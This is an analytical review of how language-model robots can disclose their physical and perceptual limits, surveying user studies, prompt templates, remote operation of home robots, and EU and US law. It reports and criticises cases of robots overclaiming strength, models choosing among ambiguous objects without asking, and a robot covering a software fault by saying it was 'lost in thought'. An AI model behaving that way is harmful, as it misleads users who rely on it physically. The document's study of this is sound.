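| "I'm a robot, so I sometimes make mistakes." | Something could go wrong, but not what | Check everything, or nothing |
| "I can't read the labels, so I can't tell which box is yours." | The limit that matters here | Get up and fetch the box herself |
| "I can't read the labels, but I can bring all three boxes for you to choose from." | The limit and a way round it | Read the labels herself |

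The first reply is an overclaim. If the robot chose a box at random, it would bring the wrong one two times in three. Language models are prone to this mistake. Yeke and colleagues tested robot planners on a set of requests, and in 420 of them several objects in the picture fitted the description. On average, six leading models declined or asked which object the person meant in only 2.6 per cent of these cases, and GPT-5.4 never did. GPT-5.4's most common mistake across the whole benchmark was to pick one plausible object without asking.

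The second reply is true of every robot and every task, so it gives the woman no reason to doubt the robot's reading more than its driving. If it lowers her trust in everything equally, she may stop using the robot for things it does well, which is also the drawback of an eerie face.

The third reply prevents the robot from bringing her the wrong tablets, but she still needs her medicine. If she is unsteady on her feet, fetching it herself may be the greater danger. The fourth reply solves this problem if the robot can carry three boxes and she can read the labels. For someone with dementia, an offer to call a carer would be safer.

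### What builders put in the prompt

A language model can give the third or fourth reply reliably only if it has information about the robot's eyesight, which builders seldom provide. Ashok and colleagues reviewed ten published studies and found that nine prompts specified an identity for the robot and six specified its task. Five covered uncertainty or failure, three covered adapting to the user, three set ethical limits and two mentioned privacy. None stated the limits of the robot's body or system, and none had the robot tell users that it ran on a language model. That disclosure may be legally required in some places, but it would not tell the woman whether the robot can read a label. The ten studies were a selection, so these omissions could be less common in prompts overall.

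Ashok and colleagues propose a prompt template with eight parts. The right-hand column shows how a builder might fill it in for the medicine robot:

| Part | What it specifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Persona and social role | A household helper that speaks plainly |
| Capability boundary | Sensors, body, memory, mobility and internet access | Can carry small boxes but can't read small print |
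| Transparency | Whether and how the robot discloses that it is artificial or limited | Tells new users that a language model writes its replies |
| Task | The main aim of the conversation | Takes requests to fetch things |
| Expectation and failure protocol | What to do about uncertainty, missing information or breakdowns | Asks when several objects fit a request |
| Privacy | How the robot collects, stores and uses personal data | Does not store what users say about their health |
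| User adaptation | Adjustments for age, language or cognitive ability | Uses short sentences |
| Ethical red lines | Harmful, biased, unsafe or illegal replies to prevent | Never recommends a dose |

They also surveyed 27 experts in human-robot interaction at a 2025 workshop. The experts worked in three groups that each filled in one questionnaire, so there were only three sets of answers. The groups worried most about invented claims, manipulation and deception, and doubted that users could reliably recognise a robot's personality. One group wrote that "subtle cues are often missed", which is a reason to state limits openly. But the questionnaire was about robot personas in general, not the template, which nobody has yet tested on users.

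The capability boundary needs the failure protocol as well, because the models Yeke and colleagues tested seldom declined unsuitable requests until the prompt explicitly allowed them to and asked for a reason. A prompt with worked examples also helped, raising GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of declining such requests from 15 to 76 per cent. However, the scoring counted an offer to do something else as declining, so this figure does not show how often the model gave a reply like the fourth one.

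### Stating limits in advance

In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot should mention its limits before anything goes wrong. They recruited 120 people to visit a mock restaurant, where an ARI robot used GPT-4 to seat them and take their orders. The robot had three versions, and each person met one of them three times. One version began every visit by explaining what it would do, warning that it might misunderstand and asking guests to repeat themselves if it did. Another mentioned its limits only when it detected a problem, by saying what it had heard and what it had expected. The third just apologised and carried on.

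| Average rating after the first visit | Apology only | Limits after a problem | Limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Would use again (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Trust in performance (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

Guests who heard about the limits in advance enjoyed the visit significantly more than those who heard only apologies, and were more willing to use the robot again. The published test statistic for willingness does not match its p-value, but comparing the averages gives a p-value of about 0.025. Ease of use and trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

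The recordings give some evidence that guests learned something useful from the advance warning. When the robot failed to hear them, warned guests repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while guests of the apologising robot seemed confused and tended to wait.

When the robot explained its limits only after a problem, it had to detect the problem first, so it gave no explanation if it heard nothing at all. A household robot that didn't detect a dropped box would also fail to explain. The restaurant robot's warnings were about hearing and conversation, so the study does not show whether a similar notice would correct beliefs about what a robot's hands can do.

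### Giving the odds

Many limits are a matter of degree. A robot that brings the right box six times in ten could say so, which would help the woman more than hearing that it "might" be wrong. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested advance reports of this kind in an online navigation task, where people could steer a robot themselves or let it steer. The reports brought people's trust closer to the robot's actual proficiency, improved performance, and slightly raised the trust people reported.

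*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots, cites evidence that percentages can be hard to interpret and act on, and that people react very differently to an expression of doubt depending on its exact wording. A robot might do better to say that it brought the wrong box in four of its last ten attempts, though only if it kept an accurate record.

A robot can also show its evidence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that robots that gather information share a photograph of what they found and a confidence score. Before picking up the box, the medicine robot could send a picture of it to the woman's tablet computer. If the picture was sharp enough, she could read the label herself without relying on the robot's judgement.

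### Refusing with a reason

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire that the player could not put out alone. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come yet because it first had to help someone leave the building. Either way, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

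Giving a reason did not soften the immediate drop in trust. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without a reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without a reason and 7.89 with one, a significant difference. The longer message was also more polite, which may have accounted for part of the benefit.

The robot in the game was able to help but had a more urgent job. Its ability had not changed, so trust in it could reasonably return to its earlier level. If a robot declines because it can't read labels, its user should keep distrusting it with labels but still trust it to carry boxes. An overall trust score could not show whether the robot's reason leads users to make that distinction.

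It is also unclear how specific the reason needs to be. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations of a failure repaired trust better than general ones. But in their own tangram experiment, a robot that said "Something might have gone wrong with me" regained about as much trust as one that named the fault. Participants could see the misplaced puzzle piece for themselves, whereas the woman in her armchair can't see that the robot is unable to read, so she depends much more on the details of what it says.

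### Explanations that sound less human

A robot's verbs may also suggest abilities it lacks. "I looked, but I couldn't see your tablets" could suggest that the robot searched the kitchen as a person would. "My camera detected no box on the counter" tells the user which sensor the robot used and where it pointed.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK how they would expect a household robot to explain its actions. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots and explained ten chores. People attributed mental abilities to the robot in 64 per cent of explanations for a plainly mechanical robot with one arm, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for the lifelike Nadine.

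These shares are high partly because Kopecka and Such defined mental abilities broadly. They counted "The fridge was empty" because it implied the robot had perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implied a desire. An engineer might say either of these about a machine without believing it had a mind. People used technical terms such as "sensor" and "scanned" more often for the mechanical robot than for the other two.

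Kopecka and Such suggest using less human-like explanations when people are likely to overestimate a robot, but they did not test this. They also asked which explanations people expected, and these may not be the ones people would find most useful. Technical wording could even make people overestimate the robot more if a phrase such as "my depth sensor" made it sound more advanced.

### Trying and failing on purpose

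Robots can also show a limit through movement. If a robot stops with its gripper round a heavy cup, an onlooker can't tell whether it is trying to lift the cup, has crashed or is waiting for permission. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for the robot to act out the attempt. The gripper stays on the cup while the elbow rises, as if the robot were straining to lift it.

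The software starts with the movement that the gripper would have made if the task had been possible. It then searches for a movement of the base, shoulder and elbow that imitates this while the gripper stays still and the arm avoids collisions. The score for each part of the body is

score = |v| × |w| × (cos θ)<sup>k</sup>

where v is the part's movement, w is the movement the gripper could not make, and θ is the angle between them. The software adds up the scores and looks for a high total, with a penalty for jerky motion. The exponent k determines how much direction matters compared with size. Suppose that the elbow could move 10 centimetres straight up, or 20 centimetres at 60 degrees from vertical. With k = 1 the two movements score the same, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one-half. With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, the straight movement scores four times as much.

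Kwon and colleagues settled the details of the movement in two preliminary studies with 60 people each. Viewers found it clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly and repeated this three times. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated two-armed robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half the viewers saw the robot act out the attempt, and the other half saw it repeatedly back away from the point where it had got stuck and return to it.

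Of the viewers who saw the acted attempt, 95 per cent ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60 per cent of the others. They also ranked the true cause of the failure closer to the top of five possibilities, at 1.98 on average compared with 3.02. Viewers saw the robot using the new method as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it.

The method works only when something prevents the gripper from moving and the robot can detect that it is stuck. It can't show a poor grip or a failure to recognise an object, so it would not help with the medicine labels. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood one failure would make better guesses about the robot's other abilities, but they did not test this.

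### Learning the limits on the first day

The woman could also learn about the robot's eyesight before she needs any medicine. Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", a set of guided sessions in which new users experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They compare this with partially automated cars, whose drivers often discover the car's limits when it fails during their first few trips.

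In such a session, the robot might first fetch the only box on the counter and then choose wrongly among three empty ones. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that users need to see both kinds of result, because failures reduce overtrust and successes reduce undertrust. Nobody has tested the full proposal, but some evidence suggests that demonstrations work. In Thellman and Ziemke's experiments, people's predictions of what a robot had perceived improved sharply after a single example, while the benefit of telling them was uncertain.

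A short session can't cover everything, so someone has to choose what to show. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, picked situations in which the robot's choice of action matters most. Their software classifies a situation as critical if the expected result of the best action exceeds the average expected result of all available actions by more than a set amount.

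Suppose a robot must pick one of three boxes of tablets, where the right box is worth 1 and each wrong box is worth −10 (the numbers are invented). The average over the three boxes is about −6.3, which is about 7.3 below the best choice. If the robot can also go round a table on the left, worth 1, or on the right, worth 0.9, the average is only 0.05 below the best choice. A guided session should therefore include the choice of box and can skip the choice of route.

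Huang and colleagues tested this with 60 people and two simulated self-driving programs, one slightly better than the other. Some people saw how each program acted in ten critical situations, while others saw random situations or a one-minute drive. Afterwards, everyone said whether they would take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical situations chose to take control significantly more often with the worse program. But the method requires users to know the task well enough to recognise a wrong choice and to notice when an important situation is missing from the program's list.

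Guided sessions also don't reach visitors, and users may need to repeat them after a software update. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose shared signals for capabilities and limits, standardised like traffic signals, so that people could apply what they learned from one robot to the next. They do not say what the signals should look like. A robotic voice could remind a visitor that a machine is speaking, but not that it can't read labels. Manufacturers would also have to agree on what each signal means. If a green light meant 99 per cent reliability on one robot and 80 per cent on another, experience with the first would mislead people about the second.

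### Comparing the options

| Option | What users can learn | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability boundary in the prompt | Any limit the builders list | Tests of models, not users | Keeping the list accurate |
| Spoken notice in advance | What to do if the robot mishears | 113 people in a mock restaurant | Time at the start of each conversation |
| Stated odds of success | How often a task is likely to work | An online navigation study | Testing the robot enough to know the odds |
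| Refusal with a reason | Why the robot won't help now | 38 players of a computer game | Making sure the reason is true |
| Less human-like explanation | How the robot gets its information | None on its effects | Possibly harder to understand |
| Acted attempt | What the robot is trying to do and what stops it | 120 viewers of videos | Extra movement, and few suitable tasks |
| Guided first session | When the robot fails and when it succeeds | Online tests of critical situations | The user's time and attention |
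| Shared signals | A few states common to many robots | None | Agreement between manufacturers |

Of these user studies, only the restaurant experiment had people talk with a language-model robot, and they did not ask it to handle any objects. None of the studies measured how accurately users could estimate such a robot's success at a household chore.

For the medicine robot, the fourth reply combined with a guided session seems the best choice. The session would teach the woman about labels in general, and the reply would remind her when it matters. Stating the odds would be useful for tasks the robot sometimes succeeds at, such as carrying a full cup.

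### Tired users, low expectations and extra trust

People may tire of warnings and stop listening. In the restaurant study by Reimann and colleagues, overall ratings of the robot that announced its limits on every visit dropped steeply among people who were extremely familiar with social robots. The researchers suggest that these people did not need the information, but there were only three of them. Builders could still reduce the risk by having a robot mention a limit only when it affects the request. The medicine robot needs to mention labels when someone asks for tablets, but not when they ask for a cushion.

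A robot that dwells on its limits may also put people off using it. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that people with low expectations use a robot less and so never discover what it can do. Guests in the restaurant study were more willing to use the robot again after hearing about its limits, which is mildly reassuring. But they had agreed to three visits, so the study could not show whether the warning would have kept them away. Offering an alternative partly solves this problem, because the woman also hears about something the robot can do whenever it tells her about a limit.

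The most difficult objection is that a fluent account of limits may increase trust. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, the robot seemed more trustworthy when it acted out a failed attempt, and the advance reports tested by Conlon and colleagues slightly raised trust. People who had seen critical situations took control from both driving programs less often than others did. In *REX* (2024), people trusted robots much more, and were much more satisfied with them, when the robots corrected problems and explained what they had done. One comment read, "Clearly, the fault was not on the robot."

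More trust can be justified, because a robot that corrects problems deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and a robot that reliably admits when it can't do something is safer to rely on. Conlon and colleagues found that people's trust also matched the robot's real ability more closely, and in the driving study people distinguished better between the two programs. The extra trust becomes a problem if people extend it to abilities the robot hasn't mentioned. After hearing the robot admit that it can't read labels, the woman might assume that it would also have told her if it couldn't detect a fall. Researchers could test for this by having a robot disclose one limit and then asking people to estimate its other abilities.

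## Is a fluent persona in a weak body deceptive?

Suppose a companion robot has an encouraging persona and arms that can each hold only two kilograms. An unsteady man tells it he is nervous about getting out of his chair, and it replies, "You can always lean on me." People often say this to offer emotional support, so a language model may well produce it. If the man takes it literally, he will put his weight on an arm that can't hold him. Nobody at the company that made the robot meant to tell him it could hold him up, so it isn't obvious that anyone deceived him.

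### The charge

The argument that such a persona is deceptive has four premises: the persona encourages users to believe something about the robot, the belief is false, the maker could have foreseen that users would form it, and users are worse off for holding it.

Fluent speech alone seems to be a fairly weak invitation to believe that a robot is physically capable. In Cha and colleagues' video experiment, speech raised ratings of a robot's physical capability much less than success at the task did. An explicit offer such as "I'll carry that for you" invites the belief much more directly. "You can always lean on me" falls in between, because it could refer to friendship or to physical support.

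Whether the belief is false depends on how precise it is. "My robot is handy around the house" is too vague to test, but an engineer could quickly check whether the arm can hold an 80-kilogram man. Most experiments on perceived capability did not compare people's beliefs with tests of the robot, so they can't show how often those beliefs are false.

It is now easier to argue that makers could foresee the problem. Engineers have known since at least 2022 that a language model may offer help its robot can't give, yet none of the ten published prompts that Ashok and colleagues reviewed included the limits of the robot's body. However, a robot may have several makers. One company may train the language model, another may build the arm, and a care home may write the persona. The company that builds the arm knows how much weight the arm can hold but may never see the persona.

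The harm depends on what the man does. If he never touches the arm, his mistake doesn't hurt him, and he may enjoy the robot's company. But he could break a hip if he stops using his walking frame.

All four premises could be true of a company that was merely careless. Many people would call that negligence and reserve the word "deception" for cases where someone intends to mislead.

### Deception about what?

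*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) defines robot deception without requiring the robot to have intentions. Under this definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as speech or a human-like gesture, in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or of someone else.

An accidental overclaim may not meet the last condition. If the model wrote "lean on me" only because the words were likely to come next, nobody had a purpose in producing the reply. But a company does have a purpose if it discovers such replies and keeps them because customers like a reassuring robot. Danaher takes this condition from Isaac and Bridewell, who count reckless disregard for the truth as a form of deception. That arguably describes a company that sells a charming robot without giving its language model any facts about the robot's body.

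Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. External state deception is about the outside world, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health to sell them treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or inner state that it has.

A false claim about an arm's strength is superficial state deception by this definition, but Danaher argues that most of what people call superficial state deception is not deception. His argument is about feelings, which people can't inspect directly even in a partner and so judge by behaviour. He thinks people should judge robots the same way, and that if a robot's behaviour consistently and completely expresses affection, they are justified in treating the affection as real. Musiał (2023) disputes this approach in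 *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*.

The argument does not fit physical ability well, because strength is not a private state. An engineer can test it by hanging a weight from the arm. Danaher leaves room for such cases. He writes that painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether it can describe their clothes or follow them with its gaze. A signal is deceptive if it is inconsistent with the robot's other behaviour. By that test, "lean on me" is deceptive because the arm gives way. But the man may learn this only by falling, whereas he could judge the robot's affection over months of conversation with little physical risk.

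Some statements about physical work belong in Danaher's other categories. A robot that falsely says it has delivered the butter misdescribes the outside world. When Linda, a Furhat robot, blamed a silence on being lost in thought, it claimed a wandering mind it lacked and concealed a software fault.

### Human-like claims and physical claims

Another criticism concerns human-like features that mislead people about what a robot is doing. Leong and Selinger (2019) call this "dishonest anthropomorphism" and classify its forms in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*. They build on an earlier law article, *Averting Robot Eyes*, which gives the example of a robot that appears to look away while a hidden camera keeps recording. According to Danaher, they worry that companies can exploit people's automatic reactions to human-like features for surveillance or manipulation, and they want robots to signal clearly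 how they differ from people.

The robot's hidden camera can do more than its eyes suggest, and its arm is weaker than it looks. Danaher criticises Leong and Selinger for treating these two problems alike, since he finds concealed capacities much more troubling. But a missing capacity can be just as dangerous for someone who relies on the robot physically. Leong and Selinger's point about automatic reactions also applies to the arm, because a man who stumbles will grab whatever looks like an arm before he has time to remember a warning about its strength.

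*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts robots by what they claim about themselves. A Level 0 robot, such as an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, claims nothing human-like. A Level 1 robot has human-like features but reminds people that it is a machine. A Level 2 robot speaks as though it had aims of its own and doesn't correct people who believe this. A Level 3 robot claims emotions, desires or a lasting self, as even a vacuum cleaner does if it says "I love to vacuum!"

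Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the standard for most uses. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives. At every level, they want users to give informed consent through a conversation about realistic scenarios, because few people read user agreements.

The levels don't measure physical honesty, as these invented replies to the man in the chair show:

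| Robot's reply | Level | What he might do if he believes it |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm just a robot, but my arm can hold your weight." | 1 | Lean on the arm and fall |
| "I'll catch you if you fall." | 2 | Walk without his frame |
| "I'd love to help, but my arm can't hold you." | 3 | Use his frame |

The safest reply has the highest level of deception. The reply with the reassuring disclaimer could put him in hospital. A company could therefore follow the framework closely and still mislead people about the robot's body.

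A robot's claims about its feelings can still affect how much people rely on it. Babel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system, even though its happiness had nothing to do with how well it could count.

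### Robots as puppets

In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) argue that people understand a social robot as a depiction, much as they understand a puppet or a play, and so are not confused when they treat it socially. The machine is a prop that portrays a character. When Hamlet stabs Polonius, the audience feels real shock but knows that no one has been hurt. In the same way, someone can feel fond of a robot dog while knowing that it is a machine.

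This is a good reply to the charge that a persona deceives people about its feelings. It is much weaker when someone relies on the robot physically. A theatre audience sits away from the action and the knife is a prop, but a robot's user is within reach of a real machine. In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot called Smooth says "Take your drink please" and a woman called Beth takes a glass of water. The character makes the offer, but the machine could drop the glass and spill water on her.

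Clark and Fischer also point out that only some features of a prop are part of the depiction. Nao's eyes make it look more human, but its cameras are in its forehead and mouth. People can enjoy the character without knowing this, but a user who covers Nao's eyes for privacy will leave both cameras uncovered. Someone who relies on the machine needs to know which of its depicted features work.

On their account, makers are also partly responsible for what people believe. They argue that people interpret a depiction partly by working out what its creator intended, as viewers do with Michelangelo's *David*. If a company advertises a robot by showing it doing housework, buyers can reasonably infer that the machine itself does housework, not just that it portrays a character who does.

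Clark and Fischer accept that people overestimate robots. In Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* (2023), Fischer warns that parents can't leave a child alone with a robot maths tutor, because it won't notice if the child is choking. Clark says designers should make such limits clearer. They don't think this conflicts with their theory, since people can know that a character is fictional and still be wrong about what the machine portraying it can do.

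The same article describes the communication researcher Byron Reeves's objection that people sometimes react to robots within milliseconds, before they have thought about pretence. Clark and Fischer reply that people understand depictions immediately too. Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. Shouting at a television is harmless, but a similarly unthinking reaction to a robot, such as grabbing its arm, could cause harm.

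A breakdown normally reminds people that a robot is a machine. According to Clark and Fischer, when a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. A language model can make this harder by staying in character. When its software failed, Linda said it had been lost in thought, which gave the listener a reason to keep imagining a character.

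*When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* (Carroll, 2023) compares social robots with Chatty Cathy, a doll that said "I love you" when a child pulled a ring in its back. The ring showed that the doll was a mechanism, whereas social robots usually hide their controls. Carroll thinks pretence becomes deception if, for example, someone hears the robot Smooth politely say "I wonder if you would like something to drink" and concludes that it can wonder. A load limit printed on a weak arm, where the user would grip it, could serve the same purpose as the ring.

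### Pretence that helps

Other writers accept that robots mislead people but think this can be justified. As Danaher recounts, Isaac and Bridewell argue that robots need some of the tact that people use. If a friend asks what you thought of their poem, you might say they must have put a lot of work into it. A robot that could never do this would be hard to live with. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose view Danaher also describes, go further and argue that a robot's emotional signals help people coordinate with it and don't require false beliefs.

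This kind of tact doesn't have to extend to what a robot says about its body. Praising a bad poem may spare its owner's feelings, but a robot that exaggerates its strength puts its owner at risk. Damiano and Dumouchel judge a signal by how well it helps people and robots coordinate. By that standard, "lean on me" fails if the robot's arm gives way when someone leans on it.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, discusses speaking machines in terms of stage magic. A magic show is a harmless illusion because the audience knows to expect tricks and doesn't depend on them afterwards. The owner of a household robot may not know to expect illusions and may depend on them, especially if the owner has dementia.

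The hardest case is when the false belief about the robot's body is useful. Suppose the man walks around his flat every day only because he thinks the robot would catch him. The exercise keeps him stronger, and on most days he doesn't stumble. Telling him the truth might stop him walking. But the robot could encourage him to walk with his frame, which would give him real support as well as confidence. Babel and colleagues accept Level 2 for exercise coaches that say "I believe in you! Keep going!", and such encouragement requires no claim about the robot's arms. A maker who wanted to justify the false belief would have to show that no honest method worked nearly as well, and that the benefit outweighed the harm from falls.

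### When a person is steering

Remote operation complicates the charge of deception because the robot may do the chore. If a hidden operator controls NEO as it empties a dishwasher, the dishes get put away as the owner expects, but the owner may wrongly believe the robot is working on its own.

1X, which makes NEO, has told buyers that human operators sometimes control the robot. Its website described NEO as autonomous by default and said owners could schedule a company "Expert" to guide it through chores it didn't know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these operators work at times the user has scheduled. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, owners can end a session at any time, and the robot's ears light up blue when an operator takes over.

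"Autonomous by default" still made the robot sound more independent than reporters described. Particle's *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* says that operators would carry out most tasks at launch, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing autonomously. In February, Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) said that the robot still needed help, and Компьютерра reported the same in October. A robot can be autonomous by default and still need an operator for most of the chores its owner bought it to do.

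In Danaher's terms, a hidden operator would involve two kinds of deception. The robot would seem to have an independence that it lacks, and it would conceal that a stranger could see into the room. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. Danaher thinks concealment is worst in a robot sold as a companion, and he calls it betrayal, because people expect loyalty from a friend that they don't expect from a machine that makes their coffee. An owner who schedules the operator isn't betrayed, but a visitor may not know what the robot's blue ears mean.

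Owners who lose track of who is steering may also misjudge what the robot can do alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a robot carries a hot cup safely 60 per cent of the time and is worth relying on only above 80 per cent. An operator using the same robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If an operator steered eight of the ten deliveries the owner has watched, then on average 88 per cent would succeed (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6). The owner might reasonably take that as the robot's own success rate and let it carry the next cup by itself. A signal such as blue ears can prevent this mistake, but only if the owner notices it and remembers the robot's record separately from the operator's.

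### Staged demonstrations

People who watch a video of a robot usually have no such signal. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from six robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing autonomous action, one from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five had no label. Token Runner could not check 1X's video because it had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering. This is a small sample, and a missing label doesn't mean someone was controlling the robot.

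A demonstration can also show a robot's hardware accurately but mislead viewers about its software. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that WIRED learned engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. The hands could make those movements, but viewers might have concluded that NEO could control them by itself.

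Tesla has disclosed some of the human help its Optimus humanoid received. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, people remotely helped Optimus robots serve drinks and talk with guests, and one robot said so when a guest asked. Guests could therefore have overestimated how well the robots could both speak and move on their own. BGR reports that Optimus also appeared to be remotely controlled at a technology expo in 2025.

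Few spectators will hurt themselves by believing a video, but some may put down a deposit or buy shares. Customers have not yet been able to rely on Optimus at home. In October 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Musk had blamed the delivery delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

Disclosing remote operation need not hurt sales. The Robot Report, a trade publication, argues that it would increase consumers' trust. A label such as "remotely operated" would also cost almost nothing to add, so leaving it out is harder to excuse.

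### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not this duty.

Article 50 does not cover implied physical ability. A robot that said "I am an AI system, and you can lean on me" would satisfy it even if the robot could not support a person's weight. The article also does not require a company to say that a human is steering, so a robot could correctly announce that it uses AI and leave its owner unaware of the operator. Data protection law may require the company to disclose who can see images of people's homes, but that disclosure concerns privacy, not the robot's abilities.

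Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Babel and colleagues suggest that some Level 3 systems may already fall under this ban. The ban could in principle cover a robot's false claim of strength, since someone who leans on the robot could fall and break a hip, which is a significant harm. But an unplanned "lean on me" from a language model would probably not count as a purposeful technique.

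Consumer law covers implied physical ability more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits advertising whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about a product's main characteristics, even if every statement in it is true. Those characteristics include the product's fitness for purpose and the results buyers can expect. A video that made a robot seem able to do housework without help could therefore break the rules.

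However, the directive protects people's decisions as customers, such as whether to buy a product, pay for it or keep it. A robot's exaggerations at home might fall under it if they persuaded the owner to keep paying $499 a month, but not if they only persuaded the owner to lean on its arm, which isn't a commercial decision.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against implied claims, including those made through staged demonstrations. A Colgate-Palmolive television advertisement appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The cream could soften real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes. In 1965 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission and held that an undisclosed mock-up in a supposed demonstration was deceptive even if the product could do what the advertisement claimed. By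 the same reasoning, a company that presented a video as proof of a robot's independence could not defend using a hidden operator by saying that the robot would one day manage the task alone, or even that it already could.

If the man in the chair fell, product liability law might help him more than any of these rules. EU courts treat a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the maker presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. His lawyer could argue that a companion robot with human-like arms and a supportive persona encourages unsteady people to lean on it, even if the manual gives a two-kilogram limit.
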